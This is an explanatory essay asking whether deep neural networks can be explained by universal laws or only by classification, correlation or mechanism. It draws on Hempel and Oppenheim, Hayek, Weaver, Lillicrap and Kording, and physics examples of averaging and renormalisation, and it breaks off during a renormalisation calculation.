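# Can complex neural networks be explained by universal laws, or only by classification?

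## What are the candidate forms of explanation?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on examples. They underlie current language models and image classifiers, but nobody can yet give a general account of why they work as well as they do. Researchers disagree about what form such an account could take. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a mathematical theory that makes testable quantitative predictions, comparable to mechanics in physics. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more doubtful. It accepts that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) has some partial theory, such as loose mathematical bounds that partly explain why more data usually helps, but it holds that the subject "defies effective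 hierarchical abstraction", meaning roughly that nobody has found a simpler, higher-level description that can replace the details underneath. If that is right, researchers may be left with classifications, correlations and descriptive formulas. People use all of these terms loosely, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean.

### What there is to explain in a neural network

A network takes in numbers that encode an image or a piece of text and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. The whole network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ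 is the set of all the weights.

Training usually starts from random weights. A single number, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then computes, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased, and moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

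θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In a toy case with one weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. Repeating the step brings w close to 3. Training a large language model applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once, and the model's loss has no such simple formula.

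"Why does the network do that?" can be a question about training, the trained network, or behaviour. Questions about training include why the loss fell at the rate it did and why training produced these weights and not others. Questions about the trained network concern how its weights turn an input into an output. Researchers can study questions about behaviour, such as why an image classifier keeps confusing two breeds of dog, without looking at the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", meaning that knowing how a network was trained doesn't tell anyone how it works. They focus on the trained network, while Simon and colleagues mainly want to explain training and its aggregate statistics, though they want their theory to cover the finished weights too.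 The two sides of the dispute may therefore be answering different questions. A law of training could hold even if the inner workings of every particular network stayed obscure, and researchers could work out completely how one network functions without learning any law.

### Laws, accidents and exceptions

Modern discussion of explanation starts from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). On their account, we explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and statements of the conditions that held at the time. Philosophers call this the covering-law or deductive-nomological model. In Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example, the column of a mercury thermometer drops and then rises when someone plunges the thermometer into hot water. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The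 laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury considerably more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the glass warms and widens first, so the column drops, and that the mercury then warms and expands more than the glass did, so the column rises.

For such an explanation to be sound, the description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must require at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true. Hempel and Oppenheim make the stronger claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" fails this standard because it contains no law and too few of the conditions.

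Both parts of this have been challenged. The best-known counterexample to the model is the flagpole, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this looks like an explanation. But one can equally deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. Deduction from a law is apparently not enough, because an explanation must also run in the right direction. The same problem arises with neural networks. Given a formula that connects a network's size with its loss, one can calculate the size from the loss, but the loss doesn't explain the size, which the developers chose.

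If Lappi, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, is right, the link between explanation and prediction is also weaker than Hempel and Oppenheim thought. In 2007 he found few if any laws in the neural and cognitive sciences "in the sense physics has them". He argued that because most of the variables that affect a brain's behaviour are unknown, a model may be unable to predict that behaviour but can still explain it if the model is sufficiently abstract.

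In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Holmberg (2022) applied the covering-law model to image classifiers and concluded that it does not fit them. Holmberg argues that training forms a classifier's function from data and labels rather than from a prior theory, so there is nothing to falsify and no law from which to deduce a particular decision. This is a fair point about what a classifier can offer to support its own decisions, but it does not rule out researchers finding laws about classifiers. Laws can describe a system that was not built from a theory, as the laws of planetary motion do.

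A general statement can be true without being a law. Suppose that every apple in a certain basket is red. As Hempel and Oppenheim observe, this does not explain why an apple taken from the basket is red. Whether a statement mentions a particular place does not determine whether it is a law. Galileo's law of free fall mentions the Earth and still counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two statements that mention no place and are presumably both true: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter. Only the one about uranium looks like a law, because a mass of uranium that large could not exist, whereas no one happens to have made a gold sphere that large. Philosophers have not agreed on what distinguishes laws from other true generalizations. Here, a universal law means a general statement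 that is supposed to hold for every system of a stated kind and that supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed. "Every network trained in this building last year had an even number of layers" might be true, but it would not help predict how many layers the next network will have.

Most generalisations outside fundamental physics have exceptions. For example, when demand for a good rises and supply stays constant, the price usually goes up. Philosophers and economists call such a statement a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") generalisation, meaning that it holds only while certain other conditions, often not fully listed, stay the same. *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that is a power law, a form familiar to people who work on large networks. The number of species S on an island grows with its area A as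 S = cA^z, where the constants c and z differ between groups of species and between groups of islands.

Ceteris paribus generalisations are hard to test because their conditions are often not fully listed. For example, a thread breaks under a load beyond its tensile strength, unless a magnet takes up the weight. We can add "and no magnet is present" to the law, but then we think of other possible interferences, with no obvious end. If the list could be completed, the result would be a universal law about a narrower kind of system. Otherwise, "ceteris paribus" might be used to excuse every failure, and the generalisation would exclude nothing. Some philosophers, such as Marc Lange, James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, respond by treating the difference between universal laws and ceteris paribus generalisations as one of degree. On this view, a universal law would hold under any change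 we could suppose, while a ceteris paribus generalisation would hold only under a limited range of changes. This view suits neural networks rather well, because researchers can often make the supposed change and retrain the network.

### Four forms of account that need no universal law

A phenomenological account describes how measurable quantities vary together without saying why. In the early seventeenth century, for example, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun, but he had no correct account of what produced these relations. Phenomenological accounts can be extremely accurate, and they can be explained later, as Kepler's laws were when Newton's laws of motion and gravitation made it possible to derive them (to a close approximation). They can also be laws, as Kepler's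 are, because whether a statement is a law depends on how far the relation holds, not on whether the statement gives its source.

A correlational account predicts one quantity from others observed with it, without showing that they cause it. Many medical risk factors begin this way. People with tobacco-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others, so an insurer could use the stains to set premiums, but scrubbing them off would not prevent cancer, because smoking causes both. More data of the same kind will not necessarily reveal that the stains are harmless. The philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to build a theory of explanation on statistical relevance alone, meaning which facts change the probability of which others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this failed because a structure in which B causes both A and C can imply the same statistical relations as a chain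 in which A causes B and B causes C. The data would look the same whether smoking caused both stains and cancer, or stains caused smoking, which then caused cancer.

A classificatory account explains a case by placing it in a class whose members share further properties. The periodic table is an example. Someone who knows an element's column knows a good deal about how it reacts, and in 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the table's regularities to predict an undiscovered element, along with several of its properties and those of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. A bird guide also sorts things into classes, but an accurate picture of a species' plumage explains nothing about how the species develops or behaves. The guide lacks the table's dependable connections between membership and further properties. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that noticing a similarity explains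 something only when it tacitly relies on laws. If they are right, a successful classification of networks would seem to be evidence for laws rather than a substitute for them. But the connections behind a useful class may hold only when other things are equal, so they need not be universal laws.

A mechanistic explanation is an account of how the parts of a system and their interactions produce what it does. The heart moves blood because its chambers contract in sequence and its valves let blood through in only one direction. A doctor who knows this can work out what a leaking valve will do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of trained networks to be mechanistic in this sense. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, just as a description of one pump would be a poor guide to repairing another that delivers the same flow by different means. The intermediate steps in the explanation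 must also match the network's activations at each layer.

### One fact, five accounts

Larger language models generally reach a lower loss. For each form of explanation, the table gives a statement that a researcher might make about this fact. The statements illustrate the forms, and some may be false.

| Form | A statement about the falling loss | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Universal law | For every network of a stated kind, the statistical structure of the training text fixes the rate at which loss falls with size. | Which parts of a given network do the work |
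| Phenomenological | Loss follows L = A/N^α, where N is the number of weights and A and α are fitted constants. | Why the curve has this shape and this exponent |
| Correlational | Models with later release dates have lower loss. | Whether size, data or better training methods made the difference |
| Classificatory | This model is a transformer (the design behind most language models) trained on varied text, and models of that class improve with size. | What the members share that makes them improve |
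| Mechanistic | The larger network contains a circuit, missing from the smaller one, that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. | Whether other large networks contain the same circuit |

A ceteris paribus version would be that more weights give a lower loss if the data and training method stay the same, which is close to how engineers talk.

All five statements could be true of one model at once, because they answer different questions. Someone budgeting for a larger model needs the fitted curve, while someone trying to remove a particular error probably needs the circuit. Simon and colleagues see their own programme this way. They class scaling laws (fitted power laws that relate loss to size, data or computation) with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, as simple empirical regularities that a deeper theory should eventually derive. They also expect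 the study of mechanisms inside networks to become the biology of deep learning, with their own theory as its physics. The dispute is over whether anything belongs in the top row of the table, and for which facts about networks.

### Three tests for a claimed law

Nobody can judge a claimed law until it is clear which designs, kinds of data and range of sizes it covers. A narrow scope is acceptable. Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and they want the theory to be explicit about its limits. A researcher undermines the claim by setting its scope after seeing where the law fails, in order to exclude those failures.

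An explanation must also succeed on new cases. In the 1770s the astronomer Johann Bode put forward a formula for the planets' distances from the sun. It fitted the planets then known but was far off for Neptune, which was discovered later. Hempel and Oppenheim say that Bode's formula had therefore never been a law. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the same criticism of much recent work on neural networks. It argues that countless theories can describe a surprising result after the fact, and that a theory's value depends on whether it predicts more broadly, not on how well it fits the data used to develop it.

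The last test is whether the claim can be used to predict what would happen if something were changed. The reference article *Laws, Scientific* gives the example of a car whose top speed on a dry, flat road depends in a regular way on how far down the gas pedal is. This relation correctly predicts how fast the car would have gone with the pedal half an inch from the floor, but it gives the wrong answer if someone has altered the engine. Similarly, a curve fitted to language models may hold when the number of weights doubles but fail when the training text or the learning rule changes. The way to find out is to make the change and train the networks.

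## Why might complexity decide the form of an explanation?

People who doubt that neural networks obey laws often start from the number of parts and how those parts interact. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument, about markets and minds, in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), and restated it in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He wanted to explain why economics had produced nothing like Newton's mechanics, and he thought the reason lay in what economists study. He rejected some economists' excuse that their field was young, since Sir William Petty, whom he called the founder of econometrics, had been a somewhat senior colleague of Newton's in the Royal Society.

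### Hayek's premises

His argument has roughly six steps:

1. The complexity of a kind of phenomenon is the smallest number of distinct variables that a model needs in order to reproduce its characteristic pattern.
2. Physics succeeded because its phenomena are simple by this measure. Living things, minds and societies are complex.
3. A simple theory of a complex phenomenon leaves out variables that matter, so it is probably false unless it carries a ceteris paribus clause. Anyone who wrote out that clause in full would no longer have a simple theory.
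4. A theory with enough variables predicts a particular event only if the investigator knows their values.
5. In complex phenomena nobody can find out all these values, and statistics about the parts cannot stand in for them when the result depends on how the parts connect.
6. The theory can therefore predict the kind of pattern that will appear, but not its details.

The definition is based on the number of variables in a model, which can be small even when a system has very many parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a model with four variables (pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas) predicts its pressure well. Air is therefore simple in Hayek's sense, at least as far as its pressure is concerned. Hayek thought competition was complex because it produces its characteristic results only among a fairly large number of people who each know different things.

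Hayek's main example of a mistaken simple theory was the belief that total employment depends on total spending. He thought this belief had guided economic policy for thirty years. He conceded that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence behind it, but he still considered it false. In his view, unemployment arose because labour and other resources were not distributed to match the demand for goods. Nobody could measure this mismatch, because nobody knew which prices and wages would have removed it. Many economists reject this diagnosis, but even if they are right, researchers may still treat a variable as the cause simply because they can measure it, and the loss of a neural network is very easy to measure.

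### Equations with blanks

Hayek called the theories that remain "algebraic". Suppose that at a price p buyers want a − bp units of some good and sellers offer c + dp units, where b and d are positive. The two amounts are equal when

p = (a − c)/(b + d)

Someone who knows none of the four constants can still work out that the price will rise if buyers become keener (a goes up), and that a legal maximum below p will leave some buyers with nothing. But whether the price will be 2 or 20 depends on the constants. In a real economy, every good has its own pair of curves, each curve shifts with the prices of other goods, and the constants depend on what millions of people know and want. Hayek quoted Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of mathematical economics, who thought it "absurd" to suppose anyone could find out all the data.

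His lecture also gives the everyday example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. An observer with full information about each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody has that information, so nobody can predict the score. But anyone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played and know what sorts of move to expect, which Hayek called pattern prediction.

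A pattern prediction can turn out wrong. Hayek said that his account of unemployment would be refuted if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant, and unemployment did not follow. He accepted that such theories rule out fewer observations than numerical forecasts do, which makes them less falsifiable by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard.

None of this implies that complex systems allow only classification. Hayek thought that economists could state true general theories of how markets work, including equations. He said the main difficulty was finding the particular facts to put into these theories, not formulating them, although *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that his method also allows for theories too incomplete to give a full explanation even with all the data. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, shows that Hayek treated complex systems as deterministic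 machines. On this view, explanation comes in degrees, because the more accurately a model specifies the system, the narrower the range of possible outcomes, until only one is left.

Hayek was wary of the word "law", which he associated with simple regularities between a few variables. But a theory would count as a universal law in the sense used here if it held for every market and predicted what kind of order would form in markets nobody has observed. Hayek's argument limits how detailed such predictions can be, but allows them to cover every market.

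### Why averages do not help

Hayek explained where statistics fails as a way to deal with many variables by drawing on *Science and Complexity* (1948), in which Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sorted the problems of science into three groups. Problems of simplicity, such as predicting the path of one billiard ball, have only a few variables. With ten or fifteen balls on the table, the calculation becomes unmanageable. With millions of balls on an enormous table, it becomes manageable again if one asks about averages, such as how far a ball travels between collisions. Weaver called problems of this kind disorganised complexity. An insurance company relies on averages in the same way when it forecasts how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

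The remaining group of problems involves a sizeable number of factors that form an organised whole. Weaver's examples include what the price of wheat depends on and why an evening primrose opens when it does. For such problems of organised complexity, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages" (quoted in Seising, 2012, *Warren Weaver's "Science and Complexity" Revisited*). Weaver hoped that digital computers and mixed teams of specialists would provide it. Hayek agreed that computers would make the calculations easy, but he was less hopeful because he thought they would not supply the missing facts.

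A neural network seems to pass from disorganised to organised complexity as it trains. Its starting weights are usually independent random numbers, and engineers use simple averages over them to choose a scale that keeps activations from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. Training then adjusts each weight in a way that depends on the others. Shuffling a trained layer's weights among its connections would leave their average and spread unchanged, but the network would almost certainly stop working.

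Hayek used computers as an example of where statistics fail. He imagined that they were natural objects, found in large numbers, whose behaviour we wanted to predict without knowing the theories built into them. He thought that no amount of statistics on their inputs and outputs would help us do so. Suppose that there are a thousand identical-looking machines, and that half of them add any two numbers typed in while the other half multiply them. Given 3 and 5, the adding machines print 8 and the multiplying machines print 15. The average is 11.5, which no machine prints, and testing another thousand machines would only make that average more precise. But someone who suspects that there are two programs can type 3 and 5 into each machine once and sort them all correctly. Statistics then become useful, for instance to find out whether the adding machines break down more often.

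The introduction to a reprint of *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* argues more broadly that knowing the code gives the investigator new hypotheses to test and a new vocabulary, in which the machines run algorithms instead of moving electrons about. This seems right, and it makes Hayek's example less discouraging than he intended. The investigator can now say that a machine "adds" or "multiplies" instead of describing every transistor. Sorting the machines this way is classification, and it explains something because the program that each class runs is known.

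Hayek probably also underestimated what one can learn from inputs and outputs alone. His objection works against averages and simple correlations, but a large neural network trained on enough examples from a single adding machine might well predict its answers to new sums. The investigator would then have to explain the network as well as the adding machine.

### Does the subject matter decide instead?

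Hayek's argument applies to anything with enough variables, whatever it is made of. On a rival view, the subject matter determines the form of explanation, because physical laws cannot capture meaning, function or history. The psychologist Weimer (2020), in *Complex Phenomena and the Superior Power of Negative Rules of Order*, writes that how things function "can never be explained by physical laws". He imagines a man who walks into a building, makes marks on a piece of paper and hands it to someone. A complete physical description would not show whether the man had withdrawn money or resigned from his job, or, according to Weimer, whether he had performed an action at all. Conversely, people can pay a bill with coins, a cheque or a telephone, and it is hard to think of a physical property shared by all these payments that a law could use.

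Similarly, an activation of 3.7 in a trained network can be a sign of a dog only because of the images that produce it and the way later layers use it. A law about such signs would therefore have to use functional terms, but it doesn't follow that there are no such laws.

Weimer goes further and argues that psychology and economics can be empirical but never experimental, because an experiment needs measurement and nobody can control psychological phenomena well enough to measure them. People differ in their histories, values and needs, so one person cannot replace another in an experiment as one electron can replace another. Whether or not this argument holds for people, it does not apply to networks. Researchers can copy a network exactly, or start again from the same random weights and change one thing in the training. The loss is a functional quantity, since it depends on which answers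 count as right, but a computer can still calculate it to many decimal places.

The economist Richard Nelson takes a milder position in *Physics Envy* (2015), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He believes that a science's subject matter strongly constrains its methods and the sort of insight it can reach. Physicists take all electrons to be alike, but finches differ even on a single island of the Galápagos, and firms differ more than finches do. Economists have looked for a stable law connecting an industry's structure with its rate of innovation and have not found one. This does not surprise Nelson, because technologies and ways of organising firms keep changing. He does not consider such sciences inferior. Molecular biologists, for example, explain quite precisely how a cell makes a protein, mostly with pictures, flow charts and words.

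Nelson's best example is the planets. A few numbers are enough to explain each planet's orbit, but explaining why the surface of Mars looks as it does takes a long narrative, even though physics and chemistry come into it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the subject matter decides the form of an explanation, because Mars is the subject in both cases. The second explanation answers a different question, for which more details matter. The philosopher Lee McIntyre similarly replies to arguments from complexity that a phenomenon is complex only under some description of it.

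Much of Nelson's case therefore depends, like Hayek's, on the number of variables an explanation needs. Describing a mixed population takes more variables than describing a uniform one, and a changing population may require new ones. Neural networks are a changing population because engineers keep altering their designs and training methods, so a regularity among one year's networks may not hold for the next year's.

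### Short training rules, long trained networks

Weimer combines his view about function with a strict notion of complexity from the mathematician John von Neumann. A system is essentially complex when even its simplest adequate model is at least as complicated as the system itself. Von Neumann conjectured that the human visual system is complex in this sense. Hayek's obstacle was that observers cannot get the facts, but even someone who had every fact about an essentially complex system would have no shorter way to describe it.

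Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, think trained networks are probably in a similar position. A programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and calculate anything about the network's activity, yet they can explain how it tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

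Lillicrap and Kording hold that understanding something requires a compact description of it, at least for humans so far. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go at that level. Go has 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with about 100 options at each. A discovery that excluded half of them would make little difference, because 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹ would remain. Players have useful rules of thumb, but the rules left out of any short list still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

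We might expect the same of networks that recognise objects or use language, because the world is full of peculiarities. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No principle yields all these facts. A network that performs as well as a person has to store many such facts, and the information in its weights comes mostly from its training data. Lillicrap and Kording cite experiments in which networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be reduced to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the reduced networks could not be read by a person.

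Lillicrap and Kording also consider the standard reply, which comes from the physics of gases. Temperature and pressure describe a gas compactly even though nobody can list the positions of all its molecules, so perhaps brains and networks have a middle level of description too. Lillicrap and Kording answer that gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything that has happened since the animal's birth. They allow that a rough middle-level model might help to predict behaviour such as eye movements. But they think no compact model could perform the difficult tasks themselves, such as recognising whatever a person can recognise.

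They infer from this that researchers currently understand networks best through the objective, the design and the learning rule, which all fit into a few equations. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. But they allow that a compact description of a trained network may yet turn up, that people should perhaps look for a proof that none exists, or that a more intelligent being might understand what humans cannot. They also set a high standard for a good description, which would let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it.

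The argument gives strong reason to doubt that everything a large network has learned could be written out in a few pages, but much weaker reason to doubt that networks follow laws. The exact state of a gas has no short description either, yet the gas laws hold because they describe pressure rather than the position of each molecule. The question for networks is whether some quantities depend on only a few properties of the weights and data. The fact that the weights cannot be compressed does not settle this question, and the differences between neurons and atoms show only that the answer may not be the same as for a gas.

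A short learning rule also explains less than it first appears to. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, but nobody can tell from it how low the loss will go or how long training will take. In Hayek's terms, it is an equation with blanks for the training data. Unlike the blanks in Pareto's equations for prices, these can be filled, because the developers have the data and can run the training. That gives them a trained network and its loss, but not a general account of why the loss came out as it did. Simon and colleagues want to derive such an account, and Lillicrap and Kording do not rule one out.

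### The case against simple mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use the argument from complexity against mechanistic interpretability, a research programme that tries to find the neurons and circuits responsible for what a model does. They think this is the wrong way to study a complex system, by which they mean one with huge numbers of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. They point out that meteorologists do not follow single molecules, and that few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

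One argument is based on size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short a text captured what the model does, the model could probably have been made vastly smaller. Shortening the description also tends to remove the rare cases that no simple rule gets right, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

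The rest of their evidence is the field's record up to May 2025, which they consider very poor. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. A 2020 paper found that these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps cannot have shown much of what the network had learned. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to carry out the task, but these did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Results like these justify doubts about the methods, but they are weaker evidence that no mechanism exists, because a method can miss a mechanism that exists.

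The argument about size has a similar limit. It shows that a paragraph cannot replace the whole model, but a researcher who wants to know why a model makes one particular mistake does not need a replacement for the whole model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach instead of one based on circuits. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the "most invariances" and to look for "generalizable rules" there. They prefer representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and strengthens or suppresses those patterns to change what a model does. They note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

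Even the strongest critics of mechanistic explanation expect general rules at a higher level. Their position is compatible with Simon and colleagues' hope for a mechanics of training, although they do not argue for one. This expectation is harder to reconcile with their own point about rare cases, because a general rule about patterns of activity also leaves out exceptions. They do not show that it would leave out fewer of the dangerous ones than a circuit diagram would.

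### Networks as orders that nobody designed

Some writing on AI policy borrows a different idea from Hayek, spontaneous or emergent order. Languages and markets are orderly, but no one planned them. They grew out of what many people did for other reasons. On this view, neural networks are similar because training finds their weights and no developer plans them. The conclusion is that some of what a network does will never have an explanation that satisfies human reason, and that laws that require complete explanations from AI companies will seem less sensible over time. Engineers may still, on this view, make networks very predictable.

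The lack of a designer is not enough to establish this conclusion. Nobody designed crystals either, and people who make the argument sometimes mention them as another example of emergent order. Yet mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that the repeating patterns of ordinary crystals fall into exactly 230 symmetry types, a classification that follows from general principles about how a pattern can repeat in space.

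The argument therefore needs a further premise, which its supporters usually take from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. If a network is irreducible in this sense, the only general way to learn its answer to a new question is to run it. Hayek's difficulty no longer applies, because every number is available, but predicting the answer takes at least as many steps as running the network. This would still limit only the prediction of single answers. The collisions in a gas may well be irreducible too, yet engineers predict its pressure without following them.

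## Can a system with many interacting parts still obey simple laws?

The gas laws work because physicists found the right variables for describing a gas. In *Complexity and social scientific laws* (1993), Lee McIntyre uses successes like this one to defend the search for laws in the social sciences. He argues that people who think complexity rules out such laws have an idealised picture of how natural science works. Natural scientists met the same obstacle and often got past it by redescribing their subject in new terms.

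### Complex under which description?

One can say that a system is complex only under a description. Seen from the Earth, for example, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves backwards for a couple of months. Ancient astronomers needed a system of circles moving on circles to reproduce these loops. Measuring the planet's position from the sun instead gives something very close to Kepler's simple ellipse, although the planet itself is no simpler. In his 1996 book on social scientific laws, McIntyre blames much of the pessimism about such laws on "descriptivism", roughly the assumption that laws about a subject must use the terms in which people already talk about it.

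This is a good answer to the claim that complexity makes laws impossible. It does little to settle whether a particular subject has laws, because it does not guarantee that a suitable redescription exists. Histories of science mostly cover the redescriptions that worked, so they are a poor guide to how often the search succeeds. It is also easy to invent a variable that makes a law true by definition. If the "difficulty" of a training run means the loss it ends with, harder runs will always end with a higher loss. A useful new variable is one that researchers can measure before they know the result.

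The Navier–Stokes equations describe many flows well even though they ignore the particles that make up a fluid. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, suggests that explanations of neural networks may likewise not need individual weights and activations, if these belong to the wrong level of abstraction. But physicists can explain why the equations for fluids can leave out the particles. They know several ways in which details stop mattering, and each has conditions that a network may not meet.

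### Averages over many parts

Averaging is the most familiar way for a system with many parts to obey simple laws. Hüttemann, Kühn and Terzidis (2013) trace the steadiness of large-scale properties to theorems about averages of many random quantities in *Stability, Emergence and Part-Whole-Reduction*. If N parts vary independently, and none varies too wildly, the fluctuations in their average are proportional to 1/√N.

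A layer of an untrained network shows how this works. The layer has N units and receives one fixed input. Its weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, scaled so that each unit's weighted sum has a variance of 2. Each unit then replaces a negative sum with zero. This halves the expected square of the sum, so the expected squared activation is ½ × 2 = 1.

In any actual layer the average will miss 1 by a little, depending on the luck of the draw. The fourth power of an activation averages ½ × 3 × 2² = 6, so a single squared activation has a variance of 6 − 1² = 5. Averaging N independent ones divides the variance by N, which makes the typical deviation

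√(5/N)

For 100 units this is 0.22, so the average will usually lie between about 0.78 and 1.22. For 10,000 units it is 0.022, so the range is about 0.98 to 1.02. Having a hundred times as many units makes the average vary a tenth as much, and we can predict this without examining any of the individual weights.

Training removes the guarantee, because it makes the weights depend on one another. Suppose that someone trains the network many times from different starting weights, and that in some runs the whole layer ends up more active than in others. The squared activations of any two units will then have some correlation ρ across the runs. If each still has a variance of 5, the typical deviation of their average becomes

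√(5 × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ])

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in any one pair of units. Yet it makes the average over 10,000 units deviate by 0.22, as much as the average over 100 independent units, and widening the network further will not reduce that deviation. *Complexity and contingency* (2017) quotes a book on complex adaptive systems that describes the general danger that, when the parts of a system are organised, their variations can reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

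Averages in trained networks can still be predictable when the units depend on one another, and dependence can even make an average steadier. For example, many language models rescale a layer's activations so that their average square is fixed, which stops it from fluctuating. Some theories of extremely wide networks describe conditions under which averages remain predictable throughout training. But in each case someone has to show that the dependence is harmless, because a large number of units doesn't guarantee a predictable average.

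An average can also be stable when the parts interact. Hüttemann and colleagues simulated a cube of tiny magnets, each of which can point up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. With 8 magnets, the overall magnetisation had no stable value. With 27, it was usually near +0.83 or −0.83 but kept jumping between them. With 125, the jumps would be about a hundred-millionth of a second apart in real time, and with 262,144 the magnetisation would last for years. It becomes stable because the correlation between two magnets falls off quickly with distance, so the sum of one magnet's correlations with all the others stays finite however large the cube becomes.

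Magnets have positions, so one magnet's influence can fade with distance. This makes them difficult to compare with a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer and there is no obvious distance over which correlations could die away.

### Why fluids and magnets behave alike

Averaging explains why one large system is steady, but not why systems made of quite different parts should follow the same formula. Physicists call this shared behavior universality. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic differences in their physical features.

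The standard example, which Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, sets out in detail, concerns boiling. A closed kettle can hold liquid water and vapour side by side, but only below a critical temperature of 647 kelvin. As the kettle approaches that temperature, the difference Ψ between the densities of the liquid and the vapour shrinks to nothing, following

Ψ ∝ ε^β

where ε is the remaining distance to the critical temperature, as a fraction. Carbon dioxide has a very different critical temperature, 304 kelvin, but the exponent β is the same for both fluids. In data that the physicist Leo Kadanoff presented in 1971, β is 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon. A magnet loses its magnetisation in the same way as it warms up, and the standard three-dimensional model of one has an exponent of 0.315, which Batterman counts as equal within experimental error. Halving the distance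 to the critical temperature therefore cuts the density difference, or the magnetisation, by about a fifth. In a two-dimensional model magnet β is only 1/8, and the cut is about 8 per cent. The number of dimensions makes a difference, while the chemistry makes none.

Physicists explain this by renormalisation, which amounts to blurring a system repeatedly. For example, they can divide a grid of 81 tiny magnets into 9 blocks of 9 and replace each block with one magnet that points the way most of the nine point. (A real calculation starts from a far larger grid.) They then shrink the new grid until its spacing matches the old one, work out how strongly the new magnets must pull on one another to behave as the blocks did, and repeat the process. Each round removes some detail and changes the strengths of the pulls. Materials that start with different pulls may reach the same final description,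 called a fixed point, and in that case they have the same exponents.

The arithmetic is easiest for a chain of magnets in which each pulls only on its two neighbours, with a strength K measured relative to the temperature. Removing every second magnet leaves a chain of the same type with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

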